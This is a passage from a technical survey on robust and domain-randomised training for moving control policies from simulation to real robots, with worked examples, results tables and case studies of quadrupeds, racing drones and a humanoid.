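Now suppose the engineer knows $b$ but estimates $a$ at 1.01, which is about 4% too low. The best gain for that estimate is −0.042, and the model predicts a cost of 44. On the real system $a + k$ is 1.008, so the controller fails to stabilise it.

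An engineer who distrusts the estimate could instead allow for any $a$ from 0.87 to 1.15, treating all values as equally likely where the objective needs probabilities. The table shows the gain each objective then selects. The last row shows a far more cautious design from Fujinami and colleagues, which uses the best gain for $a = 1.8$. All costs except the optimum of 112 were calculated for this reference.

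| Design | Gain $k$ | Cost on the real system ($a = 1.05$) | Cost if $a$ were 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum, knowing $a = 1.05$ | −0.11 | 112 | infinite |
| Nominal, $a = 1.01$ | −0.04 | infinite | infinite |
| Average, 0.87 to 1.15 | −0.19 | 141 | 500 |
| Worst-case regret, 0.87 to 1.15 | −0.20 | 149 | 415 |
| Worst 10%, 0.87 to 1.15 | −0.26 | 183 | 330 |
| Worst case, 0.87 to 1.15 | −0.28 | 197 | 327 |
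| Best gain for $a = 1.8$ | −1.24 | 1,611 | 1,564 |

The worst-case design is the best gain for $a = 1.15$, because the largest $a$ in this range always gives the highest cost. On the real system, its cost is 75% above the optimum, while the average design's cost is 25% above. If $a$ were 1.15, the average design's cost would be about 50% higher than the worst-case design's.

All four designs for the range from 0.87 to 1.15 are safe throughout it, including the one designed for the average case. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a gain that failed on even a small share of the range would have an infinite average cost.

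The gain for $a = 1.8$ stabilises every system from $a = 0.3$ to $a = 1.8$, but its cost on the real system is more than fourteen times the optimum.

### Robust Markov decision processes

With one state and one gain, finding the worst system is easy. In a task with many steps, an imagined adversary could choose a bad transition at every step, and the policy has to plan for all of these choices. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed a method for this.

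Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the state that follows. The robust version replaces the single transition rule with a set $\mathcal{P}(s, a)$ of possible ones, and assumes the worst of them:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[R(s, a, s') + V_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

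The procedure is as follows.

1. Record transitions of the real system, and estimate the probabilities of the next state for each state and action.
2. Around each estimate, build a set of distributions large enough to contain the true one with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
3. Start from the final step, where the value of each state is known.
4. One step earlier, find the distribution in each set that gives the lowest expected value, and choose the action for which this lowest value is highest.
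5. Repeat step 4 until reaching the first step.

Finding the worst distribution takes little extra computation for suitable sets of distributions, such as those that limit the relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another). Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced the problem to a search over a single number. In Iyengar's experiments, the robust method needed about as many iterations as the ordinary one, and each iteration took roughly twice as long.

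Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, in which a decision maker watched a process move at random and chose when to stop it and collect a reward. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the sets. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, and calls the experiments preliminary. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policy by construction, because that policy was optimised for the worst case within the same sets.

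The recursion assumes what Iyengar calls rectangularity, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in any other. Physical parameters usually violate this assumption. Suppose a drone has to fly out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg against the wind uses 4 units of energy and a leg with the wind uses 1, so the direct round trip uses 5 in either case. A sheltered route uses 6. A rectangular adversary can put a headwind on both legs, which raises the direct route's energy use to 8. The robust policy therefore takes the sheltered route, even though the direct route uses less energy in every wind that can occur.

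Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish uncertainty that stays fixed for the whole run from uncertainty that can change at every step. Fixed uncertainty describes a robot's mass better, but the resulting problem seems hard to solve. They therefore solve the changing version, whose worst-case cost is at least as high. In problems with a discount factor, the difference between the two worst-case costs disappears as the horizon grows. But their recursive solution still treats the uncertainty in each state separately, whereas a single mass or wind affects all of them.

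### Training on the worst simulators

Robust dynamic programming also needs a list of states, which a walking robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, approximated the CVaR objective for neural networks instead. Sampling whole simulators avoids the rectangularity problem, because each draw has one mass and one friction coefficient for the entire episode. Each training iteration works like this:

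1. Draw 240 sets of simulator parameters.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator.
3. Find the return that separates the worst 10% of runs from the rest.
4. Discard all the better runs, which leaves 24.
5. Update the policy on these 24 runs alone.

Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable. Such updates mainly discourage bad behaviour, but the policy also has to discover good behaviour. The team therefore trained on all the runs for 100 iterations, then on only the worst ones for another 100.

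The method was tested on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives the returns over a grid of parameter settings.

| Runs used for training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All runs | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
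| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomising the simulator nearly doubled the mean return. Training on only the worst 10% of runs then lowered the mean and median by about 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5%, which left only 12 of 240 runs for each update, barely raised the 5th percentile and lowered the other figures.

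The row for the worst 50% is lower than the row for all runs in every column, even at the 5th and 10th percentiles, which the CVaR objective should improve. Small differences in this table may therefore come from chance or incomplete training, but the improvement at the 10th percentile is too large to dismiss as either. A single run can also rank low because of bad luck rather than a bad simulator, since the starting state and the policy's own randomness affect the return.

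Another experiment fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, although a narrower one than when the mass had varied too. Robustness to one kind of error can therefore help with another, but all of these tests were in simulation.

### Training against a learned adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did not choose parameters to vary at all. They reasoned that modelling errors act like extra forces on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of motion. Cha and colleagues' random torques rest on a similar idea, but Pinto and colleagues trained a second neural network to apply the most harmful forces. The two networks play a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is the robot's reward with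 the sign reversed:

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^{\mu}_t, a^{\nu}_t)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the robot's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's. Training alternates between them:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, collect episodes, and update the robot's policy to raise the reward.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed, collect episodes, and update the adversary to lower the reward.
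3. Repeat both steps for a set number of rounds.

The adversary learned sensible attacks. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further or let the pole fall. In the hopper task, the adversary pushed against the hopper's motion in the air and reduced its grip on the ground.

The team trained 50 policies per task with each method. The figures below are the best policies' returns in the original simulator, with no adversary present.

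| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

In the undisturbed simulator, adversarial training achieved about 1% less return than ordinary training on two tasks and 7 to 8% more on the half-cheetah and the walker. No policy can beat the optimum, so ordinary training must have fallen short of it on those last two tasks. The adversary probably reduced this shortfall by helping the learning algorithm find better behaviour. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their return when the robots' mass and friction changed.

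The adversary's strength acts like $\alpha$ in CVaR, because stronger forces push training towards worse cases. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

Later work found other weaknesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) argues that a single adversary can fail to improve robustness. With the usual kind of network, one adversary cannot represent a strong, steady wind that blows from the north in some episodes and from the south in others. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the equilibrium of the game can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), the learned adversary may stop improving, and the robot then overfits to a weak opponent.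 Its remedy for humanoid robots is to drop the zero-sum game and reward the adversary for causing safety failures. Training against an adversary therefore does not guarantee that the policy has faced the worst case.

### Safety limits that hold on the real robot

A single number for the return forces a trade between speed and safety. The alternative is to give safety its own measure. Let $C(\pi, \xi)$ be the expected total of a safety cost, such as collisions or joint overloads, and let $d$ be its limit. The natural extension of domain randomisation is then

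$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\pi, \xi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi[C(\pi, \xi)] \le d.$$

A policy can meet this limit on average and still exceed it on the real robot. If the limit is 1 and a policy's safety cost is 0 in nine simulators and 8 in the tenth, the average is 0.8 and the policy passes. If the real robot resembles the tenth simulator, the policy's safety cost there is eight times the limit.

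As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep the average but add a penalty for uncertainty. At every simulated step, the method also predicts the next state with $n$ other random draws of the parameters. It then adds up the variances of the predictions, one for each component of the state, to get a measure of disagreement $v(s, a)$. Training uses the higher safety cost

$$\tilde c(s, a) = c(s, a) + \lambda v(s, a),$$

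where $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, since these are the ones where the real outcome is least certain. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

The method comes with a proof that any policy that meets the limit in the penalised problem also meets it on the real system, provided the penalty is at least as large as the harm that simulator errors can do. Nobody can check this condition exactly without real data, so the method uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. As and colleagues prove that this works for a suitable $\lambda$ if the mismatch is bounded. The practical risk is an effect that every simulator omits, because the simulators may then agree on a wrong prediction.

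The hardware tests used a fast remote-controlled car in five trials and a four-legged Unitree Go1 in ten. Domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR met them on both. SPiDR also scored a higher return on the real car, because the policy trained with domain randomisation often overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of return between simulation and reality. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without a fall, whereas RAMU, a robust safe-learning method run with its default settings, followed commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

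These results suggest that caution need not reduce return by much. However, the guarantee covers only safety. A policy may avoid behaviour that is safe and rewarding in reality if the simulators' predictions about it differ, and the theorem does not limit how much return is lost as a result.

### What changes as data accumulate

An engineer can make the set of plausible systems smaller by collecting data. Fujinami and colleagues studied how the three main designs improve as the number of experiments $N$ grows, for linear systems with any number of states. In each case the engineer feeds random commands to the real system and estimates its parameters $\theta$ by least squares. The designs then differ as follows:

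- Certainty equivalence finds the best controller for the estimate.
- Robust control draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate, and minimises the worst-case regret over it. (Most robust control minimises the worst-case cost. Fujinami and colleagues chose regret because it simplifies the analysis.)
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the same ellipsoid.

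They measured the shortfall as excess cost, which is the real cost of the controller minus the lowest possible cost. For each design, they proved an upper bound on the excess cost that holds after a minimum number of experiments, called the burn-in. The table gives each bound's dominant term for large $N$, without constant factors, and the part of the burn-in that differs between the designs.

| Design | Leading term of the excess cost | Burn-in grows with |
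|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})$ | $\lVert P \rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})$ | $\lVert P \rVert^{11}\tau^{16}$ |
| Robust control | $\frac{1}{N}\,d_\theta\lVert HF^{-1} \rVert$ | the larger of $\lVert P \rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |

Here $F$ measures how much information one experiment gives about each parameter, and $H$ measures how strongly an error in each parameter raises the cost. The product $HF^{-1}$ is large for parameters that matter a lot and are hard to estimate. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the parameters' contributions. The term for robust control is the largest contribution multiplied by $d_\theta$, the number of parameters. If one of 18 parameters contributes 10 and each of the others contributes 1, the trace is 27 and the robust term is 180.

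Earlier work had shown that no method can beat the rate $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ by more than a constant factor. Domain randomisation achieves this rate because the ellipsoid shrinks as data arrive. For a general sampling distribution with covariance matrix $V$, the bound contains an additional term, $2\operatorname{tr}(VH)$. If the engineer keeps the same wide distribution as data arrive, this term does not shrink, just as a wide range leaves a permanent shortfall in the one-state example.

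In the burn-in column, $P$ is the matrix version of the optimal cost in the one-state example, and $\tau$ is the larger of 1 and the strength with which commands act on the system. The number $r$ describes how wide a range of systems can be for a controller designed for one of them to stabilise them all. For the one-state system, a general formula gives $r = 2 \times 10^{-13}$, but checking the gain for $a = 1.8$ directly shows that $r$ can be 0.75. Using this larger value reduces the factor $1/r^2$ from $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to 1.8. These burn-ins are all sufficient but not necessary, so a method may work with far less data than its bound requires.

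To test the predictions, the team used 500 random seeds to simulate a system with three states, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the convergence rate of certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomisation again did better than certainty equivalence with little data and later matched its convergence rate. The pendulum test used 100 seeds and did not include robust control.

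The theory explains only part of this pattern. The proven burn-in is longer for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence, the opposite of the experimental result. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in for domain randomisation lies between those of certainty equivalence and robust control. They could not rule out that a controller that performs well on average over a wide set of systems performs very badly near the real one. They also conjecture that robust control really is slower when data is plentiful. The theory assumes that the real system is linear and has the same form as the model, so it does not cover effects missing from the simulator.

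The team also had no proof that their training algorithm finds the controller with the best average. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proved that policy gradient methods find it when the randomised systems are similar enough. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, showed that drawing new systems at every training step also leads to the global optimum, given suitable settings. Drawing new systems produced better and less variable controllers than reusing one fixed sample. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the controller stable throughout training.

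For some sets of systems, all of these designs fail. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets in which no fixed linear gain can stabilise every system, but a controller that also uses past observations can.

### Which objective to use

With little data, the nominal objective is the riskiest choice, because a small error in the estimate can make the controller unstable. In experiments by Fujinami and colleagues, both the average and the worst-case regret over a confidence set did better. Worst-case regret has the proven advantage. However, the average is much easier to optimise with a neural network, so it is the practical choice for most robots, provided the reward penalises failure heavily.

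With plenty of data, the best choice is to optimise average performance over a set of possible systems that shrinks as the data accumulate. This keeps some protection against model error and, at least for linear systems, performs almost as well as the nominal design. Robust control appears to need more data before its caution stops reducing performance.

A policy trained for the average case avoids serious failures only as strongly as the reward penalises them. Where such failures are possible, training on the worst 10% of simulators is a reasonable compromise, since it reduced the hopper's mean return only slightly. If there is a definite safety limit, a separate constraint with a penalty for uncertainty has better support, since SPiDR has kept two real robots within such limits. He and Xu judge that the conservatism of EPOpt and adversarial training helps when the real system is unknown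 and failure would be serious, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

The choice of objective can still matter less than the size of the set. In the one-state example, switching from the worst case to the average over the same range reduces the real cost from 197 to 141. Keeping the worst-case objective but reducing the largest plausible value of $a$ from 1.8 to 1.15 reduces the real cost from 1,611 to 197. For tasks that need precision, Lee therefore advises identifying the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

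## Choosing what to randomise and how widely

In the one-state example, shrinking the set of plausible systems reduced the real cost far more than changing the objective did. With a simulator, an engineer defines that set by choosing which parameters to vary and over what ranges. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that this choice strongly affects how well the trained policies perform in the real world.

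### A procedure for setting the ranges

Many teams randomise whatever their simulator allows, over ranges copied from earlier work. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, argue for testing first and randomising only the parameters that matter. Lee likewise recommends plausible ranges that respect the dependencies between parameters. A procedure along these lines has seven steps:

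1. Measure the robot as well as is practical, and write down a plausible error for each simulator parameter.
2. Train a policy on the nominal simulator.
3. In simulation, change one parameter at a time by growing amounts, and record how the return falls and where the policy fails.
4. Compare each failure point with the plausible error. Select the parameters whose plausible error could cause a failure or a large loss of return.
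5. Randomise the selected parameters over their plausible errors and retrain. Then widen the ranges in steps, and stop when the return on the nominal simulator starts to fall noticeably.
6. Test the policy on settings that it never trained on, including unfamiliar combinations, delays and sensor errors.
7. Run it on the robot.

The one-state system illustrates step 3. With the best gain for the true values, $a$ (the growth per step) can rise by only 5% before the system becomes unstable, whereas $b$ (the strength of the command) can fall by 53%. If $a$ is 3% higher than the engineer thinks, the cost rises from 112 to 252, but if $b$ is 3% lower, it rises only to 119. An engineer who is equally unsure of both should therefore randomise $a$ and can probably keep $b$ fixed.

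Testing one parameter at a time can miss failures caused by combinations. A stiff motor controller and a slow control loop may each be harmless alone but together make the robot oscillate. The parameter values at which a policy fails can also change after retraining.

Step 5 also needs some judgement. For the floor robot with the full slip penalty, any widening lowers the return, so a strict rule would permit no randomisation. The plausible error from step 1 sets a minimum width. Beyond that, the engineer has to decide how much return to give up for extra protection.

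### A four-legged robot that needed no randomisation

Xie and colleagues worked with the Laikago, a four-legged robot. An earlier team had trained the same robot in simulation for the same kinds of gait, and its policies had failed without further adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies on the nominal simulator alone, and these worked on the real robot straight away. (A trotting robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, and a pacing robot moves the two legs on one side together.)

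The team found out why through sensitivity tests, increasing one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. With the trotting policies, the simulated robot could carry an extra 9 kg on average and tolerate a delay of 17 ms. The team tested one trotting policy on the real robot, which managed 10 kg and 16 ms. The actual modelling errors were much smaller, since the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% and the delay is typically under 4 ms.

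The team then changed two design choices to resemble the earlier work. The first was the policy's input. The successful policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the team removed it. The second was the stiffness of the joints. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque,

$$\tau = k_p(\text{target angle} - \text{actual angle}) - k_d(\text{joint speed}),$$

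where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. The successful policies used $k_p = 40$, and the team raised it to 160. They trained each altered design with and without randomisation of mass, inertia, $k_p$ and delay. The table gives the average limits of three policies per row, measured in simulation.

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Worked on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
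| Pace, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity input | 18 | 12 | 22 | No |
| Pace, no velocity input, randomised | 9 | 38 | 13 | No |
| Trot, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 | Yes |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 | 17 | 18 | No |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 | 41 | 12 | No |

Randomisation greatly increased the tolerance to delay, which was never a problem on this robot. It did not increase the tolerance to extra mass, although mass was one of the randomised parameters. (The 18 kg average for the stiff trot is unreliable, because the three policies varied widely.)

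None of the altered designs worked on the robot. Without velocity input, the robot could not control its sideways motion and often fell over. Training with sideways pushes did not fix this, because the policy still lacked velocity information. With stiff joints, the robot was sensitive to exactly when a foot touched the ground, and sometimes kicked backwards when the policy acted as if the foot were on the ground. Soft joints let the foot give way, so the target angle works more like a force command.

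Randomisation also made the original design slower. A randomised trotting policy reached 0.9 m/s, while the policy from the nominal simulator reached 1.1 m/s. Each policy was as fast on the robot as in simulation, so only a comparison of the two shows that the randomised policy was at least 0.2 m/s slower than the robot could go.

Randomising delay alone, from 0 to 20 ms, raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 ms both in simulation and on the robot. The Laikago did not need this, but the Minitaur's control loop had a delay of 15 to 19 ms, which would have left almost no margin for a policy that fails at 17 ms.

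These results date from 2020 and cover moderate gaits on one robot. Xie and colleagues expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping, and noted that other robots had needed better motor models or randomised delays. A policy passes their tests if it keeps the robot upright, even if it ignores the commanded speed.

### Racing drones at four levels of randomisation

In a race, a cautious policy loses time. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two racing quadcopters, which they call the 3-inch and the 5-inch drone. The track was a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 m wide. At every step, the reward was the distance gained towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating. A collision incurred a 10-point penalty and ended the run, and missing a gate also ended it.

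The team first estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights. They then trained one policy per drone at each of four levels of randomisation. At the 10% level, training multiplied every parameter by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 (with a cap on one motor constant). They also trained a ninth policy on much wider ranges meant to cover both drones. All the policies were small networks that sent commands directly to the four motors.

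The team flew each policy three times on the real drone, for up to 12 seconds each time, and repeated each flight in simulation from the same starting position. The table shows averages over the three flights and the transfer drop calculated from them. The crash rates come from 1,000 separate runs on the nominal simulator, since the team did not report crash rates for the real flights.

| Drone | Randomisation | Simulated reward | Real reward | Transfer drop | Real gates passed | Simulated crashes |
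|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 72.8 | 5.7 | 0.6% |
| 3-inch | 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 38.7 | 0.3% |
| 3-inch | 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 14.1 | 35.3 | 0% |
| 3-inch | 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 37.0 | 0% |
| 3-inch | Two-drone policy | 69.8 | 49.3 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 5.4% |
| 5-inch | 0% | 99.3 | 13.0 | 86.3 | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 5-inch | 10% | 95.4 | 72.2 | 23.3 | 46.3 | 1.5% |
| 5-inch | 20% | 89.6 | 71.3 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 0.3% |
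| 5-inch | 30% | 74.1 | 62.9 | 11.2 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| 5-inch | Two-drone policy | 77.5 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 46.0 | 1.2% |

Policies trained without randomisation had the highest rewards in simulation but failed in reality after a few gates. Those trained with 10% randomisation earned the highest rewards on both real drones. Wider ranges reduced the real reward, and the average speed of the 5-inch drone fell from about 8.7 m/s at 10% to 7.0 m/s at 30%.

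The transfer drop shrinks at every step from 0% to 30%, so a team that judged its policies by the drop would pick 30%. But that policy earns 10% less than the 10% policy on the real 3-inch drone and 13% less on the 5-inch drone. It loses little in the transfer mainly because it was already slow in simulation.

The stopping rule in step 5 would have worked better here. On the nominal simulator for the 3-inch drone, the 10% policy earned about 1% less than the policy without randomisation, the 20% policy 12% less and the 30% policy 24% less. Stopping at the first clear fall would have selected 10% without any flights. For the 5-inch drone the losses were 7%, 11% and 25%, so the stopping point is less obvious.

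It is unclear whether 10% or 20% randomisation is better for the 5-inch drone. The 10% policy earned about 1% more reward, but the 20% policy passed two more gates per flight. With one network per setting and three flights each, differences this small could easily come from chance in training. The failure at 0% and the slowness at 30% are much larger effects and appear on both drones.

The two-drone policy flew both drones, but its real-world reward was 17% lower than that of the 10% policy on the 3-inch drone and 15% lower on the 5-inch drone. Policies specialised for one drone crashed in almost every simulated run on the other, even with 30% randomisation, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap.

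Even a wide range can exclude the real robot's parameters. For the two-drone policy, the team drew a common value for how strongly the motors roll the drone, then shifted each motor by at most 50 from that value, so no two motors could differ by more than 100. The estimates for the real 3-inch drone's motors run from 479 to 650, a difference of 171, so the policy never trained on a drone with that much imbalance. This may partly explain why it did worse on the smaller drone.

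Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the network past states, past actions or even the true simulator parameters while training over the wide ranges. None of these inputs clearly improved the reward. This surprised the team, who suggested that longer training or different settings might help. If a policy performs no better when given the true parameters, its training has probably not found the best behaviour for each drone.

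### How far the drones were from the optimum

Unusually, the drone team also computed a near-ideal lap time of 1.07 seconds by solving for the fastest possible flight of the 5-inch drone, using its identified model without air drag. The fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 seconds in reality, so the real lap was 78% longer than the computed optimum.

Only about 0.3 of the 0.83 seconds between the real lap and the optimum corresponds to the move from simulation to reality. About 0.46 seconds corresponds to flying through the centres of the gates, since the optimal lap time rose to 1.53 seconds when the team forced the computed path through them. The learned policies also flew well away from the gate edges, and their 1.6 seconds in simulation was about 0.07 seconds slower than the best time for that kind of path.

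Missing a gate ends the run and passing near its edge earns no bonus, so the reward gives the policy little incentive to fly close to the edge. Ferede and colleagues conclude that the reward needs terms that better balance risk against speed. Changing the randomisation ranges would not fix this. The computed optimum also ignores drag, so it is a little too fast for the real drone.

### How the best width varies between systems

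The 10% policies succeeded, but 10% is not a general rule. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) used far wider ranges for a drone that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in knockout races. The drone flew with one camera and no external tracking, and reached 28 m/s. The team trained six networks and named each after its fastest real-world two-lap time, in whole seconds.

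| Network | Range for most parameters | Thrust coefficient | Maximum motor speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | ±45% | ±15% | ±15% |
| M17 | ±40% | ±40% | ±33% |
| M18 | ±40% | ±40% | ±30% |
| M19 | ±50% | ±50% | ±30% |
| M22 | ±50% | ±50% | ±30% |
| M23 | ±50% | ±50% | ±40% |

The slowest network, M23, was also the most reliable, completing 38 of its 43 flights. M17 completed five of seven. The fastest, M16, finished two laps in 16.56 seconds. Its ranges were still 45% for most parameters but much narrower for thrust and motor speed, which determine how hard the drone can accelerate. This fits the advice to treat each parameter separately, since a racing policy has to leave a margin in every turn if its thrust is uncertain.

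The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because the networks also differed in their rewards and M16 started from the already trained M17. Nobody flew a 10% policy on this track, so the results do not show that such wide ranges were necessary.

Measurements from the fastest flight suggest why wide ranges may have helped. The forces and motor speeds deviated substantially from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30%, but the controller stayed stable. Aerodynamic effects are harder to model at high speed, so the plausible error is larger than for the slower flights on the figure-of-eight track. Randomised simulation predicted the real completion times well but not the crash rates, because it did not model the camera system's errors.

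Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges for the humanoid TOCABI. The narrow set varied friction and the mass of each body part by 20%, the reference set by 40% and the wide set by 60%. Other ranges also widened. For example, the maximum delay rose from 5 to 10 to 15 ms.

| Ranges | Error in forward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.345 |
| Reference | 0.201 |
| Wide | 0.265 |

These errors were almost certainly measured in simulation. The reference figure, 0.2013 m/s before rounding, is identical to the one the team reports for its randomised policy in a nominal simulator at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. Sideways and turning speeds changed little between the three sets.

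The policies were trained in Isaac Gym and tested in MuJoCo, which uses a different physics engine, so the narrow policy's large error suggests that it depended too much on the details of one engine. Testing a policy in a second engine is an easy version of step 6, and here it exposed both ranges that were too narrow and ranges that were too wide.

The same team tested its policies with every range extended by 10% beyond those used in training. The success rate of the ordinary randomised policy dropped from 94.1% to 89.5%, while that of a policy trained with random torques from small neural networks dropped only from 99.7% to 98.4%. On the real robot, with altered feet and extra batteries, all the ordinary randomised policies fell on a soft gym mat, while all the random-torque policies crossed it. The simulator's parameters did not include a soft floor, so a different kind of variation was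 a better remedy than a wider range.

Randomisation can also improve tolerance without a measurable loss under normal conditions. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to call software tools, using tasks that contained typing errors, duplicate tool names or misleading tool descriptions. On 199 clean tasks it scored 64.3%, against 63.8% for a model trained on clean tasks. The difference is not significant, but the margin of error is 6.5 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. On disturbed tasks the scores were 46.3% and 40.4%. The model also recovered more often from timeouts and other runtime errors, which never occurred in its training. One possible reason for the difference from the drones is that a language model can read many of the disturbances in its prompt, and so does not need one behaviour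 that suits them all.

### Sampling the informative settings more often

Even with fixed ranges, a policy may learn more from some settings than from others. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simulated lunar lander. Its engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13, and weak engines made landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on all strengths equally.

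Engineers rarely know the hard settings in advance, so active domain randomisation trains a second set of networks, the sampler, to find them:

1. The sampler proposes several parameter settings within the given ranges.
2. The current policy runs in each proposed simulator, and also in a reference simulator with default settings.
3. Another network, the discriminator, looks at short pieces of each run and estimates whether they came from a randomised simulator or the reference.
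4. The sampler receives a higher reward for settings that the discriminator recognises easily, because there the policy behaves differently from normal.
5. The policy trains on the randomised runs, and the cycle repeats.

As the policy learns to handle a setting, its behaviour there becomes more like its behaviour in the reference simulator, and the sampler shifts to other settings. In the lunar lander task, the sampler chose engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines and finally on weak ones.

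The team also tested the method on a small real robot arm, which had to reach targets or push a puck. They ran five policies per method, each with 25 goals, and changed the motor torque or the puck's friction between tests. Active sampling performed about as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less.

The engineer still has to choose the outer ranges, and a bad choice can do more harm than it would with uniform sampling. Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go down to 6, but the lander could hardly ever land safely at strengths below about 8. The sampler concentrated on these near-impossible settings, and the policy learned nothing useful. But the uneven sampling also revealed the mistake before any robot was involved, so the team could correct the range.

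Training often on hard settings shifts the objective from average-case towards worst-case performance, which may lower the policy's return if the real robot is close to the default settings.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Other methods adjust the ranges themselves. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand, widens a range when the policy performs well at its edge. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed a method called DORAEMON that adjusts all the parameters' distributions together. It looks for the most varied training distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

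$$\max_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid \theta, \phi) \ge \alpha.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\nu_\phi$ is the training distribution, whose shape depends on $\phi$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and for a uniform range it is the logarithm of the width. The engineer defines what counts as success, such as pushing a box to within 3 cm of its target, and sets the required success rate $\alpha$. The method works as follows:

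1. Draw simulator parameters from the current distribution, run the policy and update it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Estimate the success rate under nearby distributions by reweighting the same runs. A run counts for more if the new distribution would draw its parameters more often.
3. Move to the distribution with the highest entropy that keeps the estimated success rate at $\alpha$ or above. A limit on the size of each change prevents sudden jumps.
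4. If the success rate has already fallen below $\alpha$, move to a nearby distribution with a higher success rate first.
5. Repeat until training ends.

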